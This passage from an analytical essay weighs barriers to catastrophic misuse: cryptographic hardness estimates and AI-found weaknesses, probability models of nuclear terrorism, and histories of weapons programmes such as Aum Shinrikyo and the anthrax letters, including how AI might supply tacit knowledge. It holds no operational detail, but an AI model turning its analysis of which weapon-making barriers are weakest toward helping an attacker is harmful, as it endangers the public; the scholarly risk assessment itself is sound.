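exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The table compares other sizes with the September record. The site publishes the estimates for the larger numbers, and the same formula gives the estimates for the two smaller ones.

| Size in bits | Status on 1 December 2026 | Work relative to 896 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Factored, February 2020 | 0.15 |
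| 862 | Factored, September 2026 | 0.4 |
| 896 | Factored, September 2026 | 1 |
| 1,024 | No public factorisation | 30 |
| 1,536 | No public factorisation | 3 million |
| 2,048 | No public factorisation | 35 billion |

The two September projects provide a rough check on the formula. They took about 13.5 and 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one chip running for a year), a ratio of 0.45, while the formula gives 0.4. At the same rate, a 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum size today, would take about 10¹² GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude because the formula omits practical problems such as memory.

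This barrier can be measured, and anyone can track how it changes. In 16 days, AI-assisted engineers took on about seven times as much work as the old record required, but breaking a key of the usual size would still take billions of times more. Defenders can also raise the barrier. Doubling a key's length from 1,024 to 2,048 bits requires perhaps eight times as much computing from its owner and about a billion times as much from an attacker.

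### When the mathematics changes

All those figures hold only if nobody finds a better method. One is already known, but it needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. To prepare for such a machine, the US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements. Several of them rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

In November 2026 Anthropic's models found a quantum algorithm that attacks some of those lattice problems. Scott Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. But "hard" here describes how the required computation grows as the problems get larger. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, finds that at the sizes in use, the new attack needs vastly more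 computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. The panel expects the attack to improve soon. It also reports that Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure that the standards use for efficiency.

A more serious discovery became public on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the affected systems or published their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

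The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, as the companies point out, have always existed. Part of the apparent difficulty of breaking these systems was therefore that nobody had been clever enough to see how, and abundant intelligence removes that kind of obstacle. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, but decades of human attempts are mainly evidence of what humans can find. A week earlier, in *Every call* (2026), Aaronson had said it would be "astonishing" good luck if every current system survived AI mathematicians unharmed.

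Tracking factoring records, which improve gradually and in public, gives no warning of such a discovery. A new method can suddenly make a safe system vulnerable, and its discoverers may keep it secret.

People then have to replace the system, so secure communication is a barrier that people must maintain even where the mathematics is sound. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that many organisations don't know which algorithms they use, and that upgrading can mean replacing equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years early. The US National Security Agency has called for an immediate transition, and warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, though a new cipher cannot protect data they have already copied. Schneier (2026), in *NSA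 Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the advice because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new.

### What has anyone proved to be hard?

The most famous open question about hardness is whether P equals NP, which means whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Finding the solution to a large sudoku seems much harder than checking one, and most computer scientists believe such differences are real. The question was still open on 2 December 2026, when *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI might soon settle it.

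Proving whether P equals NP would not settle whether encryption is safe. If P equals NP, there are methods that are fast in theory, but they could still be too slow to use. If P does not equal NP, some problems in NP have no fast general method, but factoring might not be one of them. Even a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy for most of the keys people use.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes recent AI results both for and against conjectures about computational hardness. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow, and Aaronson's confidence that P does not equal NP fell from 97 to 95 per cent. On 23 November the two companies separately proved another hardness conjecture, VP≠VNP, and his confidence rose to 96 per cent.

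VP≠VNP concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that as the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size. No intelligence can avoid this using only additions and multiplications. But the theorem doesn't give the number of operations needed for a table of any particular size, and bank transfers don't depend on permanents.

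### Proofs about software

Formal verification uses proof to protect software. Someone writes down exactly what a program must never do and proves from its code that this can't happen, and another program checks each step of the proof. One proof can cover every possible input, while ordinary testing can only try a sample. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test.

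Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Ganguly combines limits of this kind with chaos to argue that no agent can work out, for every system, how far ahead its own predictions will hold, but gives only a sketch of the proof. Results like these rule out a method that works in every case, but a particular case may still be solvable. For example, AI Impacts used school trigonometry to calculate how far ahead a pinball's path can be predicted, and many individual programs can be verified even though nobody can verify every program.

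Attackers often break into computers by exploiting memory errors, such as a program reading data from the wrong place. Suppose someone proves that a program running a single thread (one sequence of instructions) cannot make a memory error on any input up to a set size. Then even a superintelligent attacker cannot find one under those conditions, because none exists.

The proof does not cover longer inputs, several threads running at once, or other kinds of mistake. It depends on the chip working as its designers specified. It also does not help when an employee gives away a password, because the intruder then uses the program as its makers intended.

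The specification can be wrong too. A payment program may provably never crash and still pay the wrong person. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) raises the same problem about Anthropic's proof of VP≠VNP, which includes 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Lean confirmed every step, but only a reader can confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Verified encryption software can also be insecure if the cipher's mathematics is weak, even when the code implements the cipher flawlessly.

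### From codes to physical harm

Nobody has a comparable result for physical harm in general. A bound on factoring applies to one task, but people might cause mass harm in many ways. Even people who steal encrypted data usually steal a key or trick its owner instead of attacking the mathematics. Closing one route to a catastrophe leaves the others open, and nobody can list them all because some may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

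Cryptographers also chose their problems for being hard and can make them a billion times harder by lengthening a key when attackers improve, whereas nobody has that control over how hard it is to cause a catastrophe.

Reassuring arguments about physical harm could still take the same form as the RSA estimate, which states an amount of work, the method it assumes and the discovery that would overturn it. An argument based on slow experiments would state how many tests a project needs in sequence, how long each one takes, and which advances would reduce either number. Luuk's model has this form, but its numbers are assumptions, whereas the RSA estimate starts from a completed factorisation.

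## Theory: many steps that can fail, many people who can try

Scholars of nuclear terrorism have tried to estimate the probability of a catastrophic attack. They usually list the steps a group would have to complete, estimate its chance of success at each, and multiply. If each step works half the time, a two-step plan works a quarter of the time, and every further step halves the chance again. A long enough list makes almost any plan look hopeless, even if no single step is especially hard.

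### Twenty barriers

In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), John Mueller, a political scientist, lists twenty barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. They concern materials, skill, loyalty, secrecy and transport, and the group has to pass all of them. Mueller first gives it an even chance at each barrier, which he considers absurdly generous. Its chance of passing all twenty is then

(1/2)²⁰ = 1 in 1,048,576.

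If the chance of success at each step is one in three, which he finds somewhat more realistic, the overall chance is 1 in 3,486,784,401. He offers these figures as illustrations and tells readers who distrust such calculations to skip them. He also attributes the long odds partly to current policy, so his list includes barriers that policy maintains as well as inherent ones.

Levi (2009), in *On Nuclear Terrorism*, uses milder figures to show how imperfect defences combine. A group with a 90 per cent chance of success at each of ten steps has a 35 per cent chance of completing them all. If better defences double its risk of failure at each step, from 10 to 20 per cent, its overall chance falls to 11 per cent. Levi points out that terrorists must succeed at every step within a single plot, so the common saying that defenders must succeed every time and terrorists only once is true only across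 many plots.

Levi adds that plots often fail through bad luck. In 1995, plotters who meant to blow up airliners over the Pacific gave themselves away by starting a fire during their preparations. But such bad luck stops a plot only if somebody acts on it. Levi thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 might have failed if the authorities had taken the hijackers' conspicuous behaviour at flight schools more seriously.

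Solving one problem can also make another worse. If Levi's hypothetical group halved its risk of failure at all ten steps, its overall chance of success should rise from 35 to 60 per cent. But it would gain nothing if each improvement doubled the risk somewhere else, as when extra scientists make the group easier for the police to find. Levi doubts that anyone understands nuclear terrorism well enough to calculate its probability, and uses numbers only to show patterns like these.

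### A much higher estimate

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, multiplies three stages instead of twenty: acquiring what the weapon requires, making it work, and using it. He allows four alternative routes through the first stage and supposes that a group picks one of them. Averaged over the four, its chance of success is 20 per cent. He puts the other stages at 40 and 70 per cent, so an attempt succeeds with probability

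0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056,

or about one in 18. Bunn also assumes that two groups in the world are capable of trying, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The risk of an attack is then 3.4 per cent a year and 29 per cent over ten years. He calls this one plausible set of values and invites readers to substitute their own.

Bunn's estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds is about 59,000 times the higher of Mueller's two figures. Spread evenly over twenty barriers, it implies about an 87 per cent chance of passing each one, compared with 50 per cent for Mueller's figure. A modest disagreement about the typical barrier therefore becomes a very large one about the whole project. Mueller makes a similar conversion in a note and finds Bunn's numbers wildly favourable to the terrorists.

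Experience can't settle which of them is right. Downes and Hobbs point out in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (2017) that Bunn's figures for one of the four routes rest on the history of two groups, neither of which succeeded. The absence of an attack in the twenty years since Bunn wrote doesn't refute him either, because his model gave that outcome an even chance.

Downes and Hobbs report that published estimates of the annual risk differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two. But the low figure, from Mueller, is the risk per attempt, and the high one, from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, is the risk over a decade. Even when both are converted to annual risks, assuming one attempt a year, they differ by a factor of more than a hundred million. Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody has enough relevant data to put a meaningful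 number on the risk. They would use the models only to show where experts disagree.

### Steps that succeed together

Multiplying average success rates gives the right answer only if people who pass one barrier are no more or less likely than others to pass the next. Mueller tried to choose barriers that are independent in this sense, but concedes that they may not be strictly independent. He argues that even if the true odds were a thousand times higher than one in 3.5 billion, they would still be one in 3.5 million.

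The correction may need to be far larger than a thousandfold. Suppose one group in ten is very capable and passes each barrier 95 per cent of the time, while the others pass 45 per cent of the time. The average is 50 per cent, as in Mueller's generous case. But the capable groups pass all twenty barriers 36 per cent of the time, so a group chosen at random succeeds 3.6 per cent of the time instead of once in a million. If the average falls to one in three but one group in ten is still that capable, the chance remains 3.6 per cent, which is more than a hundred million times Mueller's figure for that average.

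Mueller would deny that any such group exists, and he may be right. But his denial is a claim about the most capable attackers, so an average over all attackers can't support it.

Being able to retry has a similar effect. If a group can try each barrier three times, with even odds each time, it passes a given barrier 87.5 per cent of the time and all twenty about 7 per cent of the time. This applies only where the group can continue after a failure, and many of Mueller's barriers concern secrecy and loyalty, where a single betrayal can end the project.

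Attackers can also choose among routes. The four in Bunn's model have chances of success between 5 and 30 per cent, so a group that knew which was best would have a 30 per cent chance at the first stage instead of the average of 20. Bunn accepts that adversaries adapt, but his calculation fixes their choices in advance. Downes and Hobbs trace this weakness to the method's origin in engineering, where it was used to estimate the reliability of nuclear reactors. Terrorists, unlike valves, look for the weak point in a safety system. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to other hostage-taking and to assassination, which in the end killed as many civilians. Downes and Hobbs argue that a good model would predict attackers' choices, whereas these models take those choices as inputs.

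### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, objects to this whole style of argument. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, on the grounds that he had to survive six stages at about 50 per cent each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. Yudkowsky blames three common mistakes:

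- People judge each stage by what they believe now, when they should imagine that every earlier stage has already succeeded. In the example of the capable groups, a group that has passed five barriers is probably one of the capable ones, and its chance at the sixth is 86 per cent, not 50.
- They overlook other ways to reach the goal, so some of the listed stages may be unnecessary.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list produces a lower answer. Mueller remarks that one of his barriers could as easily be three. At even odds for each, that change alone would cut the final chance to a quarter, although the task would be exactly as hard as before.

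Yudkowsky goes too far when he recommends never reasoning this way. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, and all three mistakes are in what people put into the calculation. One commenter on his post, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters routinely broke questions into stages. Silver's forecast is also a single case, which Yudkowsky discussed because it was going wrong. Mueller complains about the same habit when he writes that people remember the long shot that succeeds and forget the many that don't.

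Ignoring the stages is an error too. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives the rule that two things together are never more likely than either alone. For example, a vice president can't be more likely to become president because the president is removed from office than to become president for any reason. People break this rule when extra detail makes a story more convincing. A detailed account of a terrorist plot can mislead them this way, even though each new detail is one more thing that has to go right for the plotters.

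### Many attempts

So far the calculations have mostly concerned one attempt. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is about 1 per cent in ten attempts and 63 per cent in a thousand. The table compares these results with Mueller's two figures (top rows) and Bunn's (last row).

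| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 350 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 35,000 |
| 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 5.6% | 44% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

Mueller thinks hundreds of serious attempts at nuclear terrorism are hardly realistic, though he can imagine a dozen. He also expects defenders to learn from each failure, so that the chance of an attempt succeeding (p) falls as attempts accumulate.

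Allison (NDU Press, 2018) uses the same formula to argue for alarm when he explains the investor Warren Buffett's view that nuclear terrorism is virtually inevitable. If the risk is a constant 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one attack in fifty years is 99.5 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed 10 per cent. With one attempt a year and Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, the chance over fifty years would be about one in 21,000.

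Real attackers also differ in ability. Ten thousand attempts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of success add about as much risk as a single attempt with a 1 per cent chance, so many unskilled attackers may add less risk than one competent group.

### What AI could change

AI could raise p by helping with some of the steps, but the effect depends on the steps where it doesn't help. Suppose a project has three independent steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and AI's help raises a step's chance to 90 per cent.

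| Steps with help | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One | 1 in 11,000 |
| Two | 1 in 120 |
| All three | 73% |

Each improvement multiplies the chance of success by 90. But as long as one step remains at 1 per cent, the whole project's chance can't exceed 1 per cent, however good the help with the other steps, so nearly all of the increase in danger comes from the last improvement.

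This weakest-link logic can be reassuring. If a project depends on something that advice can't supply, such as closely guarded material, even a brilliant adviser changes little. But that holds only if the obstacle blocks every route. A series of harmless improvements is also a poor guide to whether the next one will be harmless. In the table, observers who saw AI help with two steps would have been right both times to call the project unlikely to succeed, but would have had no warning from that record about the third.

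AI could also increase N. In *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of Levi's book, Potter notes that many terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, seem to avoid operations they expect to fail, so even imperfect defences can deter them. Potter cites an American estimate that cocaine leaving South America for the United States had a 35 to 70 per cent chance of arriving. A drug smuggler can absorb such losses and send more, but someone with a single irreplaceable cargo might not risk it. This deterrence depends on what people believe about their chances. An AI that only made them overconfident would lead to more attempts, largely by people with little ability, without making any attempt more likely to succeed.

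AI could also change how closely success at one step is linked to success at the next. A human expert in one subject is often a novice in another, which helps to keep that link weak. An AI competent in every subject could make an ordinary group more like the capable one in ten that can pass many barriers. It could also weaken the trade-off that Levi describes, because a group that needs fewer experts has fewer people who might talk. However, the company that runs the AI may have a record of what the group asked.

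Separate attempts may also become linked. If many groups rely on the same AI and it has a blind spot, they will tend to fail together. For a given average p, this lowers the chance that anyone succeeds. But a new version without the blind spot would improve all their chances at once.

A reassurance argument therefore has to limit p, N and the correlations, because a low value for one isn't reassuring if the others are unknown. To keep the chance of any success below 1 per cent over a thousand independent attempts, p must be below about one in 100,000. Watching attempts fail could hardly establish that, since even a thousand failures in a row would be compatible with a p of 0.3 per cent. Analysts have to estimate the probability of completing each step, for the most capable group likely to try rather than the average one. If multiplying those estimates gives a probability of one in billions,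 a mistake in the argument is much more likely than the event.

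## Case histories: why past weapons programmes failed or succeeded

Only a few groups and governments have tried to build weapons for mass killing. Their histories are the main evidence about which obstacles stopped them and which merely slowed them down.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained people and several years to work. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a physician. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse, and after a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections he set out to cause it.

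From 1990, Aum Shinrikyo released large quantities of what it hoped were biological weapons in and around Tokyo. Nobody seems to have been harmed, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult's chemical weapons did kill people. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured 6,252, according to *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011). This toll was terrible, but far smaller than the cult intended, since it was trying to end the world.

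In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. They found that the leaders did most of the key work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from skills they could have used. The absolute authority of Asahara, the cult's head, got projects started and funded quickly, but it also put people with poor technical judgement in charge of them. Accidents were frequent, and the cult had trouble spreading what it made.

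Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks several other obstacles would have stopped the cult's biological programme even if it had overcome the one that probably did. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because the cult failed too early to leave much evidence about how hard the later steps are. Aum was also unusually inept. Members visited an archive in Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for earthquake machines, and Bleek attributes the cult's struggles as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task.

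The police could have stopped Aum much sooner. Neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Fear of the police still hindered the cult considerably. In 1990, when officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Danzig and colleagues conclude that even intermittent enforcement can badly disrupt such work. They also warn against taking comfort from a group's failures, because Aum failed many times before its successes.

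Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. However, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of a book on the subject, reports that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, said his organisation became interested in such weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Exaggerating how easy a weapon is to make can therefore increase the number of attempts.

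### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bleek knew of only one other attempt by a non-state actor to make and spread this kind of biological weapon, and it was Aum's.

The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A committee of the US National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one specialist with legitimate access and a well-equipped laboratory succeeded with anthrax where the wealthy cult Aum Shinrikyo had failed. This suggests that the right expertise and access matter more than money or numbers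 of people. An AI could give others some of that expertise, but not the access.

Five deaths is far from a catastrophe, but the sender may not have wanted one, since some of the letters included advice to take penicillin. The death toll is therefore a poor measure of what the sender could have done.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practice or from one another, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that it is crucial to making nuclear weapons. If every designer died without training a successor, they say, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and later generations would have to redo much of the work.

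The Soviet bomb is one of the main examples in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet agents a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Soviet scientists set out to copy the design and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it. But Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The four years therefore reflect a shortage of material as well as skill.

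The early history of Livermore, an American weapons laboratory founded in 1952, comes closer to isolating the effect of skill. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its staff had access to everything the older laboratory at Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two test devices failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower the device stood on. This comparison is also imperfect, because Livermore's designers were trying something new.

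Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early, but probably doesn't stop it. He also points out that tacit knowledge can become unnecessary. When biologists first used PCR to copy DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so anyone who can operate the machine can now do PCR. Tacit knowledge may therefore be a barrier only until somebody automates the task.

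### State biological programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, makes a similar case about biological weapons but puts more weight on how programmes organise and manage their work. She and a colleague interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet programmes. Her Georgetown University journal article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet factory that received samples and extensive instructions for making an anthrax weapon that scientists had designed elsewhere. The factory's staff could not make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions.

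Even excellent civilian scientists had much to learn before they could do weapons work. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that leading virologists at a new Soviet institute took about five years to acquire the expertise, with experienced people teaching them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

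When she asked veterans whether terrorists could make such a weapon, they tended to say at first that it would be easy, but they changed their minds after she had them describe every stage. They may have remembered difficulties that they had stopped noticing. But dividing a task into many stages can also make it look harder than it is, as Yudkowsky warns, so their change of mind is weaker evidence that the weapon is hard to make than it seems.

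Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the Eden and colleagues collection, accepts that these weapons are hard to make but complains that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never defines success. For example, she counts South Africa's programme as a failure, although it did its main job of supplying death squads with the means to assassinate people. Hymans also cites the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979. He thinks it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city, yet by her account the Soviet Union was still years away from large-scale tests of an anthrax weapon. A programme can fail to produce the kind of weapon an army wants, one it can store, aim and rely on, and still be capable of causing a catastrophe.

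The Soviet programme produced anthrax bacteria by the hundreds of tons, even though its scientists faked results and central planners interfered constantly. Bad organisation may be a much more serious obstacle for a small group, which, unlike a superpower, can't make up for waste by spending more.

### Secrecy against learning

People learn a craft faster when they can ask questions, watch others and compare mistakes. Managers of a covert programme have to restrict all three, so they divide the work into compartments and limit who may talk to whom. They also often choose staff for loyalty. According to Hymans, Iraq's biological programme began with fairly good scientists but soon replaced them with firm supporters of the ruling party.

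In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that leaders of violent groups need records and regular communication to control their followers, but that both help the police find them. Michael Kenney, who studies how militants learn, distinguishes technical knowledge, which a manual can convey, from practical skill, which takes experience. A group can download a manual in private, but practising produces noise, smells and mistakes that other people may notice.

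This conflict between secrecy and learning is a strong reason to think the need for skill hinders attackers more than honest scientists. But the argument depends on other people acting on what they notice, as the untested samples from Aum's building show. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants the treaty banning biological weapons to include inspections, partly because a programme that merely expects one may stop work, move its equipment or destroy its records.

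### A bomb on paper

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began a secret test of how much a small country could achieve without classified information. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two later left. They could use the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with the committee monitoring them only in writing, to prevent unintended hints. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that they considered credible without a test, according to the National Security Archive (2025). An official at the laboratory told them that it would have produced an explosion comparable to the one at Hiroshima.

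The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the evidence doesn't support the common claim that the Nth Country Experiment proved the bomb is easy to design (*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, 2012). Censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation, and in the surviving fragments the reviewers call the physicists' confidence in their predictions unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects that the explosion would have been much smaller than the physicists expected. Papers that the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken his case somewhat. In one, a State Department official describes the design as workable, and in another, the official who ran the experiment calls it a success. But nobody outside the government can check either judgement, and the device was never built.

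Even a complete success would have shown only that very good physicists can design a nuclear weapon. The three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the official who ran the experiment doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also worked openly within a weapons laboratory, so they never had to hide, recruit or buy anything. The experiment left out producing the plutonium, which by its own estimate would have required a plant costing about $60 million (roughly $600 million today) and several hundred people to run it.

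The difficulty of getting fissile material, the special uranium or plutonium that explodes in a nuclear weapon, has been the more dependable obstacle. The National Security Archive still considers it the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Aum bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. Daly, Parachini and Rosenau conclude in *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* that, judging by the cult's efforts and al-Qaeda's, large resources and even a state's protection do not guarantee success, and that swindlers have cheated sophisticated buyers. They credit strict controls with reducing the opportunities, but also report that international inspectors failed to prevent the loss of some reactor fuel, so the part of this barrier that people have to maintain has gaps.

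The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the complete weapon because it had too little uranium. Dennis writes that it could not have produced enough for another bomb before January 1946. The bomb worked, so a complicated project can succeed the first time. But this project had thousands of staff, including some of the best physicists in the world, and they did not have to hide from their own government, so it is poor evidence about what a small group could achieve.

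### The dispute today

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in the Hear This Idea interview that efforts to build nuclear weapons face two barriers, material and knowledge, while the main barrier to biological weapons is knowledge. If so, AI's effect on biological risk depends heavily on how much of that knowledge it can convey.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argue that AI can convey a great deal of tacit knowledge and that relying on such knowledge as a barrier may create "a false sense of security". They discuss Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist with no real scientific training who used the internet to teach himself to make the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. He had to adapt instructions and solve unexpected problems without anyone teaching him in person. Brent and McKelvey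 identify the separate abilities that made him succeed, and argue that AI models can put many of them into words. They report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance in their own biological test case.

Breivik's case shows that one determined person can replace an apprenticeship with reading and persistence. But Brent and McKelvey chose his case for their RAND paper because he succeeded, and many other people have tried to build bombs and failed. Breivik was also working with chemicals, which are more predictable than living organisms, and Bleek thinks Aum's history shows that tacit knowledge matters more in biology. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the RAND paper, reports that Brent and McKelvey consider Breivik's work easily more complex than the relevant laboratory work. Even if they are right, complexity is only one source of difficulty.

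Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), write for SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics. They complain that people use one term for very different things, and distinguish three kinds:

- **Weak:** judgement that experts could put into words but often don't.
- **Somatic:** bodily skill, such as muscle memory.
- **Communal:** knowledge that a team holds together through its shared practices.

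Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tells a story in the interview that involves the first two. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements on sapphire that Western scientists could not match and suspected were invented. A Russian visitor later showed a British laboratory the trick, which was to grease a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The trick fits in one sentence, so an AI that had read it could pass it on, but the British team still needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

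Jia and colleagues think it is more useful to ask how long a skill takes to learn. They rank laboratory skills from routine techniques, which people learn in days or weeks, to diagnosing undocumented failures, which takes years to learn. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse would not require it. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so basic competence is common. However, most of those graduates learned from teachers in working laboratories and did not have to hide what they were doing.

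In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that people learn biology as they learn plumbing or surgery, by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced, and that a novice alone might take weeks to understand why an experiment had failed. She expects automation to weaken this barrier eventually. One reader with laboratory experience replied that she exaggerates how much skill ordinary techniques require, and that Aum Shinrikyo's "freakish incompetence" may not recur.

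In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's more basic objection is that an AI gives a novice only instructions, and the novice can't tell which of them are wrong. She adds that communal knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, so no individual can acquire all of it. Laboratory trials can measure whether novices fail to notice an AI's errors, but few could reproduce the years of teamwork in a state programme.

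Part of the disagreement is about what the attacker is trying to do. SecureBio's scientists discuss whether a novice could carry out laboratory work that others have already described. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley discusses a whole weapons programme, in which that work is only one stage. Both could be right, in which case her evidence would be reassuring about attackers who need such a programme, but much less so about those who don't. The history of state programmes can't show how many harmful projects need one, because states were trying to build military weapons.

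### What a handful of cases can support

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book covers the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and Aum's. Even if all five had failed completely and were a fair sample, the true success rate could be as high as 45 per cent. They are not a fair sample. Historians know about Aum because it attacked people and the police caught it, and about the Soviet programme largely because scientists defected and the state collapsed. Groups that gave up early have left little trace, which makes success look more common than it is. A programme that succeeded and stayed secret would also be missing, which would make success look rarer, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

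The records of the known cases are also incomplete. Censors have redacted most of the Nth Country Experiment report, and Danzig and colleagues stress that much about Aum remains uncertain even after years of interviews with its leaders.

A few cases can still refute a general claim. Aum's record shows that money, scientific training and determination are not always enough, and the Soviet factory's record shows that good instructions are not always enough either. The Hiroshima bomb shows that a first attempt can succeed, and the anthrax letters show that killing with a biological weapon doesn't always take a large organisation. But these cases don't give the probability that the next attempt will succeed.

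We also can't tell from these histories what an AI adviser would have changed, since none of the programmes had one. If Aum failed because its scientists lacked judgement, good advice might have made the cult far more dangerous. But Asahara might have ignored the advice if the cult failed because he put the wrong people in charge and persisted with bad ideas. Danzig and colleagues found evidence of both problems, so Aum's failure is only weak evidence that a similar group with an AI would fail too.

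## Attack statistics: what the rarity of mass attacks shows

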